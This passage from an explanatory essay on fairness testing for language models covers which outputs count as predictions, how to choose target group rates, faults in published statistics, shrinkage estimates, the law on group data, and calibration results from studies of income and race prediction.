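Fixing the use also reduces the other difficulties. A lender has to check only the traits that matter in lending, although some combinations of these traits will still be rare. An employer with two models can test directly whether its final hiring decisions are fair, instead of inferring this from each model.

Anthis and colleagues accept that a language model can do any conventional prediction task, but reply that this isn't how people mainly use these models or how companies advertise them. They have a fair point about how little one test covers. Even a defender of testing has to accept that a result applies only to a particular model, prompt, population and use. A developer therefore can't certify a model once for all its customers, and a lender that expands into another country has to test again. Some uses, such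 as fiction, have no real outcome for the predictions to match.

### Finding out how people use the model

Anthis and colleagues call for evaluations tied to specific uses and the harms those uses could cause. They doubt that "trick tests", such as checking whether a model links a pronoun to the right person in a sentence, will give good evidence that a model is fair or unfair. They also want companies to share information about how people use their models, since outsiders can't otherwise design realistic tests.

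In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) propose that the companies that provide a model disclose which businesses use it and in which fields. Otherwise, when a product discriminates, the provider and the business can each blame the other. Businesses that build products on the model would disclose which social groups their users belong to, how the product adapts to individual users and what people do with it. Collecting group labels can put noncitizens and queer people at risk, so Raman and colleagues suggest that companies could share demographic data only with auditors and government agencies. They don't recommend that providers try to remove all bias in advance. A model that can no longer handle racist language, for example, may be unable to find the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races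 from owning or occupying homes.

The population, use and output being tested determine which prompts an audit should contain. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) defines a model's context by how and where people use it and who is involved, such as a human resources department screening job applicants' résumés. According to *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), an audit whose queries don't represent the population the model serves can overestimate or underestimate the disparity between groups. Several auditors can pool their results to cover more people, but each auditor's queries reflect a different part of the population, and an auditor who colludes with the provider can submit made-up results.

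Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, recommend first stating the scale of measurement, the concept to be measured, the outputs to be examined and the population. They also call for a justified threshold for concern, which will vary with the use. A chatbot that produces offensive content 1% of the time may be acceptable as a general assistant but not as mental health support. They found that three widely used measures of stereotyping had scales that could not be compared with one another, and that none defined acceptable performance.

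### Outputs that could count as the prediction

Even for a fixed use, a language model produces several things that a tester could call its prediction, and each needs a different comparison.

| Output | What to compare it with | Criteria that make sense |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score for a described person | That person's actual outcome | All five |
| Stated statistic about a group | The published rate or distribution | Mean calibration, base rate tracking |
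| Mix of people across repeated generations | A target distribution | Mean calibration and base rate tracking, with the target rate in place of the base rate; demographic parity if the target is the same for every prompt |
| Word probabilities in a template | How often each word follows in real text | Calibration, for text rather than people |
| Confidence in the model's own answer | Whether the answer is correct | Calibration within groups, equalised odds |

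For a risk score, the only new requirement is that the descriptions in the prompts come from the right population.

A stated statistic is a single number, such as the share of US nurses who are women, or a set of numbers, such as an age group's answers to a survey question. Mean calibration requires the number to be right, and base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups to be right. Using a group's correct rate as every member's score gives the same result as the model that scored workers only by age group. Those scores would fail equalised odds, but that would not be a fault in the statistic.

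Repeated generations change what counts as the group and what counts as the outcome. In the income case the prompt gives each person's sex, but in stories about nurses the occupation defines the group and the character's gender is the outcome. For *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models to create a US chief executive 30 times each. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women, far above women's share of US chief executives (33.0%), their share of US residents (49.8%) and an equal split (50%). Equalised odds has no meaning here, because an invented person has no true gender. Zheng and colleagues argue that the standard criteria do not determine a target rate either. They ask evaluators to state what they are counting and for what purpose, whose representation matters, how much weight each person gets, and which data source they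 use.

The tester must also decide what to do with characters whose traits are unclear. Zheng and colleagues report these separately instead of guessing. They also distinguish prompts that don't mention demographic traits from prompts that require the model to specify them, since the two kinds gave different results.

Tests based on word probabilities use templates such as "The nurse said that" and compare the probabilities a model gives to the two pronouns that could follow. If "she" gets 90% of the probability given to the pair, the model is predicting how often "she" follows that phrase in text, which may differ from the share of nurses who are women. The two can differ even if the model predicts text perfectly, because writers may mention a person's gender more often when it is unusual, or write more about some nurses than others. Comparing word probabilities with a base rate therefore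 assumes that the proportions of male and female nurses are the same in text as in the workforce. Truong and colleagues prefer measures based on finished outputs, which they describe as more reliable and which do not require access to probabilities.

When the output tested is the model's confidence, the outcome is whether its answer is right. The groups can be the people the questions are about or the people who ask them, and the base rate is the share of correct answers in each group. Calibration within groups then means that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time in every group. The model's predictions about people can still be miscalibrated. Suppose a model is 80% confident about each of 200 people, and predicts that 100 of them earn over $50,000 and the other 100 do not. If it is right about 90 people in the first hundred and 70 in the second, its confidence is calibrated,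 because 160 of 200 answers are correct. But its risk scores are too low for both hundreds, at 0.8 for the first, of whom 90% earn over $50,000, and 0.2 for the second, of whom 30% do.

A single response is not on the list because it has no rate to compare with a group's rate. Some tests still give single responses a fairness score. In *SHARP* (2026), judges check each response for signs of unfairness, such as different standards for different groups. The score may be useful, but *SHARP* states that it does not estimate demographic parity or equalised odds.

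### Restating the criteria for generated text

In *Generalizing Fairness to Generative Language Models via Reformulation of Non-discrimination Criteria*, Sterlie, Weng and Feragen (2024) tried to adapt the standard criteria to text. In the table, A is a sensitive trait, R is a score, Y is the true outcome, C is a category that describes the generated text, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

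| Criterion | Closest criterion above | For scores | For generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Demographic parity | A ⊥ R | A ⊥ C |
| Separation | Equalised odds | R ⊥ A, given Y | C ⊥ A, given Y |
| Sufficiency | Predictive equity | Y ⊥ A, given R | Y ⊥ A, given C |

On paper, the only change is from R to C. The experiments change more than that.

To test independence, Sterlie and colleagues had GPT-4 write 3,000 very short stories about people in given professions, and identified each character's gender from names and pronouns. They measured the link between gender and profession with normalised mutual information, which is 0 only if every profession has the same share of women, as independence requires. The result, 0.426, shows dependence, but not whether the stories are inaccurate. Suppose there are 20 equally common professions, ten of them 88% female and ten 12% female.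 A model that reproduced these rates exactly would score 0.23, and one that always gave characters the majority gender would score 0.48. Even the second score is well below 1 because the measure can't reach 1 when there are many more professions than genders.

Sterlie and colleagues compared GPT-4's stories with official statistics and showed that the model exaggerated real differences. For example, women held 51% of cafeteria attendant jobs but appeared in 100% of the stories about them. This comparison tests mean calibration, and a model that passed it would fail independence. Part of the exaggeration may come from the temperature setting of 0.5. At that setting, a model that gives "she" a probability of 0.7 and "he" 0.3 writes "she" about 84% of the time.

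Testing separation and sufficiency requires questions with correct answers, so Sterlie and colleagues used questions from a medical exam. In each prompt, a nurse and a doctor give different answers. The researchers told the model that only one answer was correct and that "he" or "she" was right, then asked who was right. The pronoun reveals the gender of the person who is right but should not affect the answer. When the nurse was right, GPT-4 wrongly chose the doctor 28% of the time if the pronoun was "she" and 59% if it was "he". When the doctor was right, it wrongly chose the nurse 18% of the time for "she" and never for "he". The researchers also tried questions that need no medical training, such as whether a doctor or a nurse performs an operation. GPT-4 made no mistakes without pronouns, but on five of six questions it was wrong every time the pronoun went against the stereotype.

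Separation still compares error rates between groups here, and real-world differences can't justify a failure, because the pronoun's gender doesn't affect which answer is correct. But Y is now an entry in an answer key rather than something that happens to a person, such as repaying a loan. The restated criterion therefore tests whether gender makes a model less accurate at a task, not whether the model's predictions match any fact about men or women.

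Sufficiency loses more of its meaning, because it compares how often the model is right when it chooses the nurse, and this depends on how often the nurse is the correct answer. The researchers set that share at half of the prompts, and the model's choice of the nurse was right 80% of the time for "she" and 100% for "he". If the nurse were correct in three-quarters of the prompts, the same error rates would raise the 80% to 92%. In a loan dataset, the corresponding number is a base rate determined by the world. Sterlie and colleagues describe the three criteria as mutually exclusive, but an imperfect model can satisfy all of them when base rates are equal, as they are if the nurse is correct in half of the prompts for each pronoun. Calibration cannot be checked, because C is a category and contains no probability.

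The restated criteria are therefore good for finding stereotypes that interfere with a model's work. Sterlie and colleagues acknowledge, however, that small changes in wording could alter the results, that a developer could train a model to pass these particular templates, and that a model that passes may still be biased.

### A worked specification

Suppose a statistical office wants to compare incomes across age groups, but some people skipped the income question. It considers using a language model to fill the gaps. The four-part statement that Truong and colleagues recommend would say that the office wants to measure, in percentage points, the error in the difference between age groups, in the model's income scores, for employed US residents. A test needs more detail:

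| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Model | One named version, with fixed settings |
| Population | Employed US residents aged 16 and over who reported their income in one year's American Community Survey |
| Groups | Under 30; 30 and over |
| Prompt | Ten characteristics from the person's record, then a question with two lettered options: income above $50,000 or not |
| Output | The probability of the letter for "above", divided by the total for both letters and averaged over both orders of the options |
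| Outcome | Whether the income in the record is above $50,000 |
| Criterion | Base rate tracking |
| Tolerance | One-tenth of the difference between the base rates |
| Sample | 20,000 people from each group, chosen at random |

Base rate tracking suits this use because the office needs the predicted difference between age groups to be accurate. An error that affected both groups equally would not distort the comparison. The tolerance is a fraction of the real difference because a fixed number of points could be too loose if the groups were similar.

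If 20% of the younger group and 40% of the older group earn over $50,000, the claim to be tested is that the groups' average scores differ by 18 to 22 percentage points. Samples of this size leave a margin of error of about one point. The claim passes if the whole range of plausible differences is within the tolerance and fails if the whole range is outside it. If the range is only partly inside, a larger sample is needed. For example, the claim would fail with average scores of 0.24 and 0.39, because they differ by 15 points, 5 fewer than the true difference, even though each average is within 4 points of its group's base rate.

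The test population still differs from the one the office cares about, because people who skip the income question may not resemble those who answer it. To check this, the office would need incomes from another source, such as tax records, for some of the people who left the question blank.

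## Choosing the target rates and finding reliable group data

The statistical office in that example wants to know what people actually earn, so it has no target to choose. Someone who asks a model for stories or pictures of chief executives could aim for women's actual share of chief executives, their share of the population or an equal split, or could decide to have no target. Any target based on real rates needs figures accurate enough to test against.

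### Actual rates

The usual argument for using actual rates is that people learn about the world from what they see. Researchers tested this with image search results in a study announced by the University of Washington (2015). They compared the top 100 Google image results for each of 45 occupations with US labour statistics. Women were 11% of the people shown for "CEO" but 27% of US chief executives, although the two figures were within five percentage points for nearly half of the occupations. The researchers also asked volunteers to estimate how many men and women worked in a job, then asked again two weeks later after showing them manipulated search results. On average, the search results accounted for 7% of the second estimate. This effect is small, but it came from a single viewing.

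Pew Research Center (2018) made a similar comparison and found that women were somewhat underrepresented in images of most of the jobs it examined. Image generators can be much further off. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) grouped occupations by women's share of the workers in Finland. Where that share was between 40% and 60%, 48.4% of Ideogram's images showed women, compared with only 3.2% of those from OpenAI's DALL·E 3.

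The actual share of women among chief executives depends on which chief executives we count. Women are 33.0% of all US chief executives in the labour statistics that Zheng and colleagues cite. They run 11% of the 500 largest US companies (Lake, 2026) and 6.8% of the 500 largest in the world (Fortune, 2026). A model that portrays 11% of chief executives as women is therefore accurate for the largest US companies, but shows only a third of women's actual share of the occupation nationwide. The user's location may matter too. Anthis and colleagues consider it an open question whether search results for "CEO" should be balanced or should reflect the chief executives where the user lives.

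Even a precisely defined actual rate may be the wrong target. Zheng and colleagues point out that education, hiring practices and discrimination all affect who holds a job, and that a story can portray the work accurately without matching the makeup of the workforce. They would use workforce rates to simulate a workforce or reconstruct a historical one, but not by default. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) compares invented profiles with real rates but treats those rates only as descriptive, because they may reflect existing inequities.

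### Equal rates and other chosen targets

An equal split suits a user who wants to show that anyone can do a job. It requires no data and doesn't change with the year or the country. With more than two categories, however, the shares depend on how the categories are defined. If they are Christian, Muslim, Jewish and unaffiliated, each gets 25% of the characters. Dividing Christians into Catholics and Protestants makes five categories of 20% each, so Christians get 40%. Equal shares also give each member of a small group more weight than each member of a large one.

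For these reasons, Zheng and colleagues prefer to weight people equally. If a prompt names a country, their target is the make-up of its resident population, so the target for a US chief executive is 49.8% women. They present this as a premise that others may reject. Because the target is the same for every role, about half of all fictional US nurses would have to be men, and readers who learn about nursing from such stories would be misled.

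They applied this target to 51,840 outputs from six models, covering six roles in 12 places. They measured distance from the target using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that here runs from 0 to 1. When the prompts required the model to state each character's traits, the models' average distance for race, religion and sexual orientation was between 0.508 and 0.606. Replacing the target with equal shares changed the distance for individual combinations of place, role and trait by about 0.3 on average. Some distances rose and others fell, so each model's overall score dropped by only 0.04 to 0.07, which shows that an overall score can understate the effect of changing the target.

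A user can also choose a compromise between the actual distribution and an equal split. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a method for image generators in which the user states the target openly, and one setting averages the two. For US chief executives, that would give about 41.5% women. However, the method uses a language model to estimate the actual distribution, so any errors in that estimate would carry over into the target.

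The case for having no target is that no single story is wrong and a user may have no good reason to prefer one distribution over another. The software can sometimes leave the decision to the user. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", which doesn't specify gender. A translation tool can offer both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor".

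### When the facts settle the answer

In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem* (2025), Gemini depicted America's Founding Fathers as Native American, Black and Asian men, and showed an Asian woman and a Black man as Nazis in 1943 uniforms. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained for Google that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users all over the world might ask for, say, a picture of football players. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". A varied target is defensible for football players in general, but Google mistakenly let it apply to prompts about specific historical groups, where the facts limit what an accurate picture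 can show.

Wang, Phan and colleagues call the ability to recognise real differences between groups "difference awareness". They divide fairness tests into three kinds. Descriptive tests have factual answers, and normative tests depend on values that the tester should state. Correlation tests leave open whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. A request for a story about a chief executive is ambiguous in the same way, so the target rate can't be chosen from the prompt alone.

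Their own test has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions, four descriptive and four normative. In half of each set, the right answer singles out a group, such as the one that is overrepresented in an occupation. In the other half, the right answer treats the groups alike. Difference awareness is the share of the first half that a model answers correctly. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model wrongly singles out a group in the second half. A model with 700 correct answers in the first half and 300 such errors in the second scores 0.70 on both measures.

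The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two established bias tests but seldom above 0.75 on this one. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling a model to avoid bias usually made its difference awareness worse, even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation could answer, after this instruction, that neither sex was. Newer models may score differently. The researchers also reviewed 37 earlier benchmarks and found that 32 gave higher scores to models that treated all groups alike, so a model could do well on them while getting group facts wrong.

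Resnik (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that a model can't learn from its training text which group differences it should use. Resnik compares three statements: a nurse is a healthcare worker, a nurse is likely to wear blue at work, and a nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is true by definition. The other two happen to be true, and it would often be wrong to act on the third, for instance by assuming that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. The training objective rewards a model for predicting text, and all three patterns help it do that, so someone has to supply the target from outside the training text.

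Resnik also draws a stronger conclusion, that developers can't remove harmful biases from models built this way. One reason is that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, also penalises it for moving too far from the original model. Resnik admits having no proof that models fail to represent the distinction between acceptable and unacceptable associations. A model can often explain the distinction when asked, though Resnik replies that this doesn't show what associations remain inside the model. The argument is convincing about the training objective but less convincing about finished models, because developers can clearly change their output rates. In the test by Zheng and colleagues, for example, the US chief executives were mostly or entirely women, which is unlikely to be true of those in the models' training text.

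### The data each criterion needs

A tester can use published rates to check mean calibration and base rate tracking if they know each scored person's group. To check calibration within groups and equalised odds, they also need each person's outcome, linked to that person's score. For example, a tester with only the published income rates could find that the model that gives every worker either 0.1 or 0.6 passes mean calibration and base rate tracking, but could not discover that it fails equalised odds.

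Published rates can still show that scores are not calibrated within groups. For example, 20% of the younger workers earn over $50,000, so an average score of 0.30 for them would be enough to reject calibration. An average of 0.20 would match the published rate but would not confirm that the scores are calibrated.

The published rates must also describe the people who were scored. If a bank compares its applicants' average score with a national rate, any gap could come from the model or from differences between applicants and everyone else. Some errors in the published rates matter less for base rate tracking than for mean calibration. If a survey understates the share of high earners by three points in both age groups, a test of mean calibration is off by three points, but the difference between the groups is still right.

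### Faults in published statistics

A published rate applies to one place and period. The share of women among US chief executives was 27% in the 2012 statistics and is 33.0% in the recent ones, so a target copied from an old study may be out of date. Methods also change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date* notes that its 2025 averages are not strictly comparable with other years, because a government shutdown prevented the bureau from collecting data in October. The bureau also updates the population estimates used in its figures every January.

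Such changes can be larger than the errors a tester is looking for. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*, the number of employed white people fell by 4.9 million between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, while total employment fell by 0.7 million. Over the same year, the number of workers outside the three racial groups in the table rose from 6.8 million to 10.2 million. A shift this large probably reflects a change in how the survey counts or classifies people. It lowered the white share of workers from 75.7% to 73.1%, so a model that matched the first figure exactly would seem wrong when compared with the second.

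Data are also missing for the workers outside those three groups. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that its racial groups don't add up to the total because it doesn't present data for all races. The problem is worse internationally. Zheng and colleagues found usable data on sex for all 12 places in their study and on religion for 11, but on sexual orientation for only six and on race for only five. The data on sex were an imperfect match, because the sources report sex while a story indicates a character's gender.

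Occupation titles in prompts often don't match official categories. The American Community Survey's *Sex by Occupation for the Civilian Employed Population 16 Years and Over* (2026) lists registered nurses separately from other nurses, and a prompt about "a nurse" could mean either. Its estimate for other nurses in one small population is 497, with a margin of error of 582. A tester could merge the two categories, but the target would then cover a different group from the 87.8% figure, which is for registered nurses.

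Surveys also depend on what people say about themselves. The income in a survey record is the amount a person reported, so if someone forgets to mention a second job, an accurate prediction may count as an error. People who decline to answer may also differ from those who answer.

Administrative records can mislead in a different way, by measuring what an institution did instead of what people did. Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups commit an offence, but the police catch half of the offenders in one group and a quarter in the other. The recorded rates are 10% and 5%. A model that matched the records perfectly would predict twice as much offending in the first group, and it would pass every test based on those records. More records would not fix this, because the error comes from how they are made. Similarly, medical records show who received a diagnosis, which depends partly on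 who could see a doctor, and lenders have repayment records only for people whose loans they approved.

### Estimates for small groups

A survey of a small group can give an estimate far from the true rate even if everyone answers truthfully. For a simple random sample of n people and a true rate p, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a true rate of 30%, this is 6.5 percentage points for 50 people and 0.65 points for 5,000, so surveying a hundred times as many people reduces the error only tenfold. About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, which is 12.7 points for 50 people (roughly 17% to 43%) and 1.3 points for 5,000. Weighted surveys usually have larger errors than this formula gives.

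The model's outputs are also a sample, so the rate measured from them is uncertain. When Wang, Brignac and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for 50 profiles of women, none was conservative, but with so few profiles the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 7.1%. When they used women's names instead and generated 500 profiles, none was conservative either, and the upper limit fell to 0.8%.

Statisticians can improve estimates for small groups through shrinkage, which combines the group's own rate with a prediction based on other groups. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, use this formula:

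estimate = w × (own rate) + (1 − w) × (prediction), where w = A/(A + σ²).

Here σ² is the squared standard error of the group's own rate. A measures how far the predictions usually are from the groups' true rates. To estimate A, they take the squared gap between each group's observed rate and its prediction, subtract the part expected from sampling error, and average the results across groups. If the average is negative, they set A to zero and use the prediction alone.

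Suppose we observe a rate of 30%, and a regression model that uses characteristics such as education predicts 40%. If the model's predictions are typically off by five percentage points, then A = 0.05² = 0.0025.

| | Group of 50 | Group of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| σ² | 0.0042 | 0.000042 |
| Weight on the group's own rate | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| Combined estimate | 36.3% | 30.2% |

The large group's estimate barely moves, but the small group's moves most of the way to the prediction. If the assumptions hold, the small group's estimate has a typical error of about 4 points, compared with 6.5 for its own rate alone and 5 for the prediction alone.

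Fogliato and colleagues used shrinkage to estimate how accurately language models answer questions on different topics. Its mean squared error was on average 30% lower than that of the groups' own rates and 20% lower than that of the regression predictions. But in a test of generated text on BIG-bench, a benchmark with mostly large groups, shrinkage did slightly worse than the groups' own rates.

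Shrinkage can hide the differences a fairness tester wants to find, because it moves the estimate for a small group that really is unusual closer to the regression's prediction. The tester should therefore also report the group's own rate and sample size. The prediction shouldn't come from the language model being tested, because the model's errors would then move the target towards its own answers.

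### Recording who belongs to a group

Group rates also depend on how each person is assigned to a group. People can state their own group, an official can record it, or software can infer it from other information, such as a name. These methods can classify the same person differently, so a tester should use the same method for the scores and the target where possible.

Mistakes in group labels tend to make groups look more alike. Suppose 20% of people in one group and 40% in another have the outcome, the groups are the same size, and we give 10% of each the wrong group label at random. The measured rates are 22% and 38%, so the difference shrinks from 20 points to 16. If the group with the 20% rate has 9,000 members and the other has 1,000, half of the 1,800 people labelled as members of the smaller group don't belong to it. Its measured rate falls to 30% and the difference to about 10 points.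 A model that matched the true base rates would then appear to exaggerate the difference between the groups. If the errors depend on the outcome, they can also make the difference look larger than it is.

Zheng and colleagues' software labels a character's trait only when the text states it, and doesn't infer identity from names, occupations or cultural cues. When they compared it with human labels, its average precision (the share of its labels that were right) was 90.5%, and it found about 94% of the labels it should have. Because unstated traits go unlabelled, gender was the only trait they could compare across all six models when prompts didn't ask for demographic traits.

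### What the law allows

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal a person's race, religion, health or sexual orientation, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Age and sex are not restricted in this way. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process restricted data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems.

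US rules on collecting group data vary by field. Under Regulation B, the main federal rule on equal access to credit, lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race, religion, national origin or sex, but mortgage lenders must request some of this information so that regulators can check for discrimination. A bank may therefore be able to test its mortgage model by race but lack the data to test its credit card model.

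Using group data in predictions may be prohibited even where collecting it for a test is permitted. Wang, Phan and colleagues note that US federal law generally prohibits discrimination based on protected traits but has many exceptions, such as when a job genuinely requires a trait. They also see a recent trend in US law towards treating groups alike, but don't think it necessarily rules out algorithms that take group differences into account. Since 1991, the Civil Rights Act has barred employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that corrected a hiring model's scores separately for men and women could therefore break the law even if the correction made the scores more accurate.

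## Measuring how far a model departs from known group rates

Once testers have reliable group data that they can lawfully use, they can measure how far the model's output differs from those data. The method depends on whether the model scores real people or generates fictional ones.

### Scores for described people

A test of risk scores turns each person's record into text, reads the model's probability for the answer, sorts people by group and by score, and compares the scores with the outcomes. In their income test, Cruz and colleagues sorted people into ten equally wide bins, with scores from 0 to 0.1 in the first bin, 0.1 to 0.2 in the second, and so on. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

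ECE = Σ (share of people in the bin) × |average score in the bin − share of the bin with the outcome|.

For example, if a model gives 30 of 100 people a score of 0.9, but only 70% of those 30 have the outcome, its scores for them are too high by 0.20. If it is right about everyone else, the error is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06.

Chance inflates this measure more in small groups than in large ones. Even a perfectly calibrated model has some error in a sample, because the share of people in each bin who have the outcome varies by chance. If people are spread evenly over the ten bins, this variation alone produces an error of about 0.10 in a group of 100 people, but only about 0.01 in a group of 10,000. A small minority's scores can therefore seem less well calibrated than the majority's even when the model is equally well calibrated for both. The measure also ignores direction, so a group whose scores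 are all 0.1 too high gets the same error as one whose scores are all 0.1 too low. A comparison of groups should therefore report the signed difference too.

Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models from 2024 or earlier on about 160,000 people. The table shows some of their results. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers trained XGBoost, a conventional statistical model, on 1.5 million records but gave the language models no examples.

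| Model | Calibration error, from answer letters | Calibration error, from a written number | AUC, from answer letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, before instruction tuning | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 70B, after | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, before | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, after | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 7B, after | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| XGBoost | 0.00 | n/a | 0.90 |

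Gemma 7B ranked people almost as well as the much larger models, but its probabilities were useless because it was highly confident that everyone earned over $50,000. Before instruction tuning, the models' scores clustered around 0.5, which understated how much the characteristics reveal about income. After tuning, many scores were close to 0 or 1. Llama 3 70B went from underconfident by 0.07 on average to overconfident by 0.22, but ranked people equally well. Tuning also pushed scores towards 0 and 1 when the prompt gave only a person's race and place of birth, which are not enough to predict income with confidence.

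For the three largest racial categories in the data, the researchers also plotted the share of people who earned over $50,000 at each score. The two worst models, the tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B, scored Black people an average of 0.17 and 0.13 lower, respectively, than Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income. If an Asian person and a Black person each had a 60% chance and the Asian person scored 0.60, a gap of 0.17 would give the Black person a score of 0.43. A lender who required at least 0.5 would then reject only the Black applicant. These two models' scores therefore fail both calibration within groups and predictive equity. The other models had no gaps as striking, and a few untuned models erred in the opposite direction. These figures are now mainly of historical interest.

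### Race predicted from names

Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, tested newer models on a different outcome, the race that voters reported when they registered. The models had to predict it from each voter's name and county. The standard method for this task is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial make-up of people with the person's surname in the US census and adjusts it for the racial make-up of the area where the person lives.

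Dasanaike scored each racial category by the probability that a model gave to the category's first token. For voters in Florida, GPT-4o's expected calibration error was 0.16, compared with 0.10 for BISG. GPT-4o was overconfident, but it ranked voters better than BISG did. Its average precision for Black voters was 0.90, compared with 0.77 for BISG, where 1 means that every member of a group scores above everyone else. The newer GPT-5.4 ranked voters slightly worse than BISG for three of the four racial groups in Florida and clearly worse for Hispanic voters.

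The calibration figures depend on a sample with 2,500 voters from each of four racial groups, whereas about 60% of voters in the actual electorate are White. Suppose BISG gives some voters a 0.60 chance of being White, and 60% of such voters in the electorate are White. If the rest are a typical mix of the other groups, only about 25% of the voters with this score in the balanced sample will be White. BISG would then appear badly miscalibrated, although its scores are correct for the electorate. GPT-4o's prompt did not include the equal group sizes either. The two errors are therefore hard to interpret as estimates of either method's error in the actual electorate.

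Dasanaike also trained a small classifier on labels that a language model had assigned. Its calibration error was only 0.03, but when Dasanaike used its probabilities to estimate racial gaps in voter turnout and neighbourhood income, the estimates were off by 6.6 percentage points on average. Estimates based on the language model's own labels were off by 2.1 points. A classifier can be calibrated over a whole sample and still make errors that vary with where people live, and these errors distort any comparison that depends on place.

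Many users will ask a model only for the most likely category and count the answers. These counts can be far from the true rates and can vary greatly with the model's settings. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91% of a balanced sample of voters White, when the true share was 25%. It classified only 33% of voters correctly, compared with 73% with reasoning off. High reasoning made Gemini 3.0 Flash slightly more accurate.

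Counting labels works well where names clearly indicate the group. Gemini 3.0 Flash's estimates of each religion's share of India's population differed from the census by an average of 0.3 percentage points. It was less accurate in Uganda, where it put the largest ethnic group, the Baganda, at 24.7% instead of 16.5%, and in Costa Rica, where it found almost none of the Indigenous population. Dasanaike observes that models tend to overpredict the largest group when groups share names. Counting labels would cause this even if the model's probabilities were perfect, because everyone with an ambiguous name would be labeled as a member of the most likely group. Adding up the probabilities instead would give the correct share.

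### Unequal results without a faulty model

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that it can be misleading to treat any difference between groups in a measure such as accuracy as evidence of unfairness, as testers often do. As with Hedden's coins, even an ideal model, which always gives the true probability of the outcome given what it knows about a person, will usually perform unequally across groups, because some groups contain more people whose outcomes are hard to predict.

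In the earlier example of younger and older workers, the model gives everyone a score of 0.1 or 0.6. Both scores are calibrated in both age groups, and the model predicts "over $50,000" for those who score 0.6.

| | Score 0.6 | Correct | Score 0.1 | Correct | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger workers | 200 | 60% | 800 | 90% | 84% |
| Older workers | 600 | 60% | 400 | 90% | 72% |

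The model is 12 points less accurate for older workers because more of them have a score of 0.6, where predictions are less certain. Its accuracy is the same for any two people with the same score. Only information that better separates high earners from low earners could close the gap, so more data on older workers or better calibration would not help.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a comparison that takes such differences into account. They reweight the whole population until it resembles the group in some chosen respect, calculate the model's performance on the reweighted population, and subtract this from its performance on the group. In the example, we could match the older workers' scores by giving 60% of the weight to people who score 0.6. The reweighted accuracy is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 90% = 72%, the same as the older workers' accuracy, so the difference in scores explains the whole gap.

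A tester can match people on their characteristics or outcomes instead of their scores. The right choice depends on why the groups differ. If people with the same characteristics have the same chance of the outcome whatever their group, matching on characteristics will explain the gap for a model that ignores group membership. If the groups differ only in their base rates, and people with the same outcome have similar characteristics in every group, the tester should match on outcomes. Matching on scores tests predictive equity regardless of why the groups differ.

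The researchers tried this with conventional models on the same census income task, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Differences in the groups' characteristics explained much of the variation in performance, and adding race as an input improved predictions only a little. When the task was to predict who had public health insurance, adding race improved predictions for nearly every group, and differences in characteristics generally didn't explain the variation in performance.

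A model can be poor even if the gap between groups disappears after matching. Matching on characteristics can remove the gap for a model that ignores group membership and fits everyone badly, just as it can for an ideal model. Pfohl and colleagues also assume that the data represent the population and record the outcome correctly. If either assumption fails, the adjusted comparison may be as misleading as the unadjusted one.

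This explanation can't account for the racial gaps that Cruz and colleagues found. They compared people with the same actual chance of a high income, and the prompts stated each person's race. An ideal model with that information would be calibrated for every race, so a gap of 0.17 is an error in the model's probabilities.

### Counting generated people

*Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of model-invented people with official figures. The researchers asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium to "Generate a profile" of a US worker in each of 41 occupations. Every profile had seven fields, including name, age, gender, ethnicity and salary. Each model received 10,000 separate requests per occupation, except DeepSeek, which received 1,000. The researchers then compared the results with US labour statistics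 for 2023.

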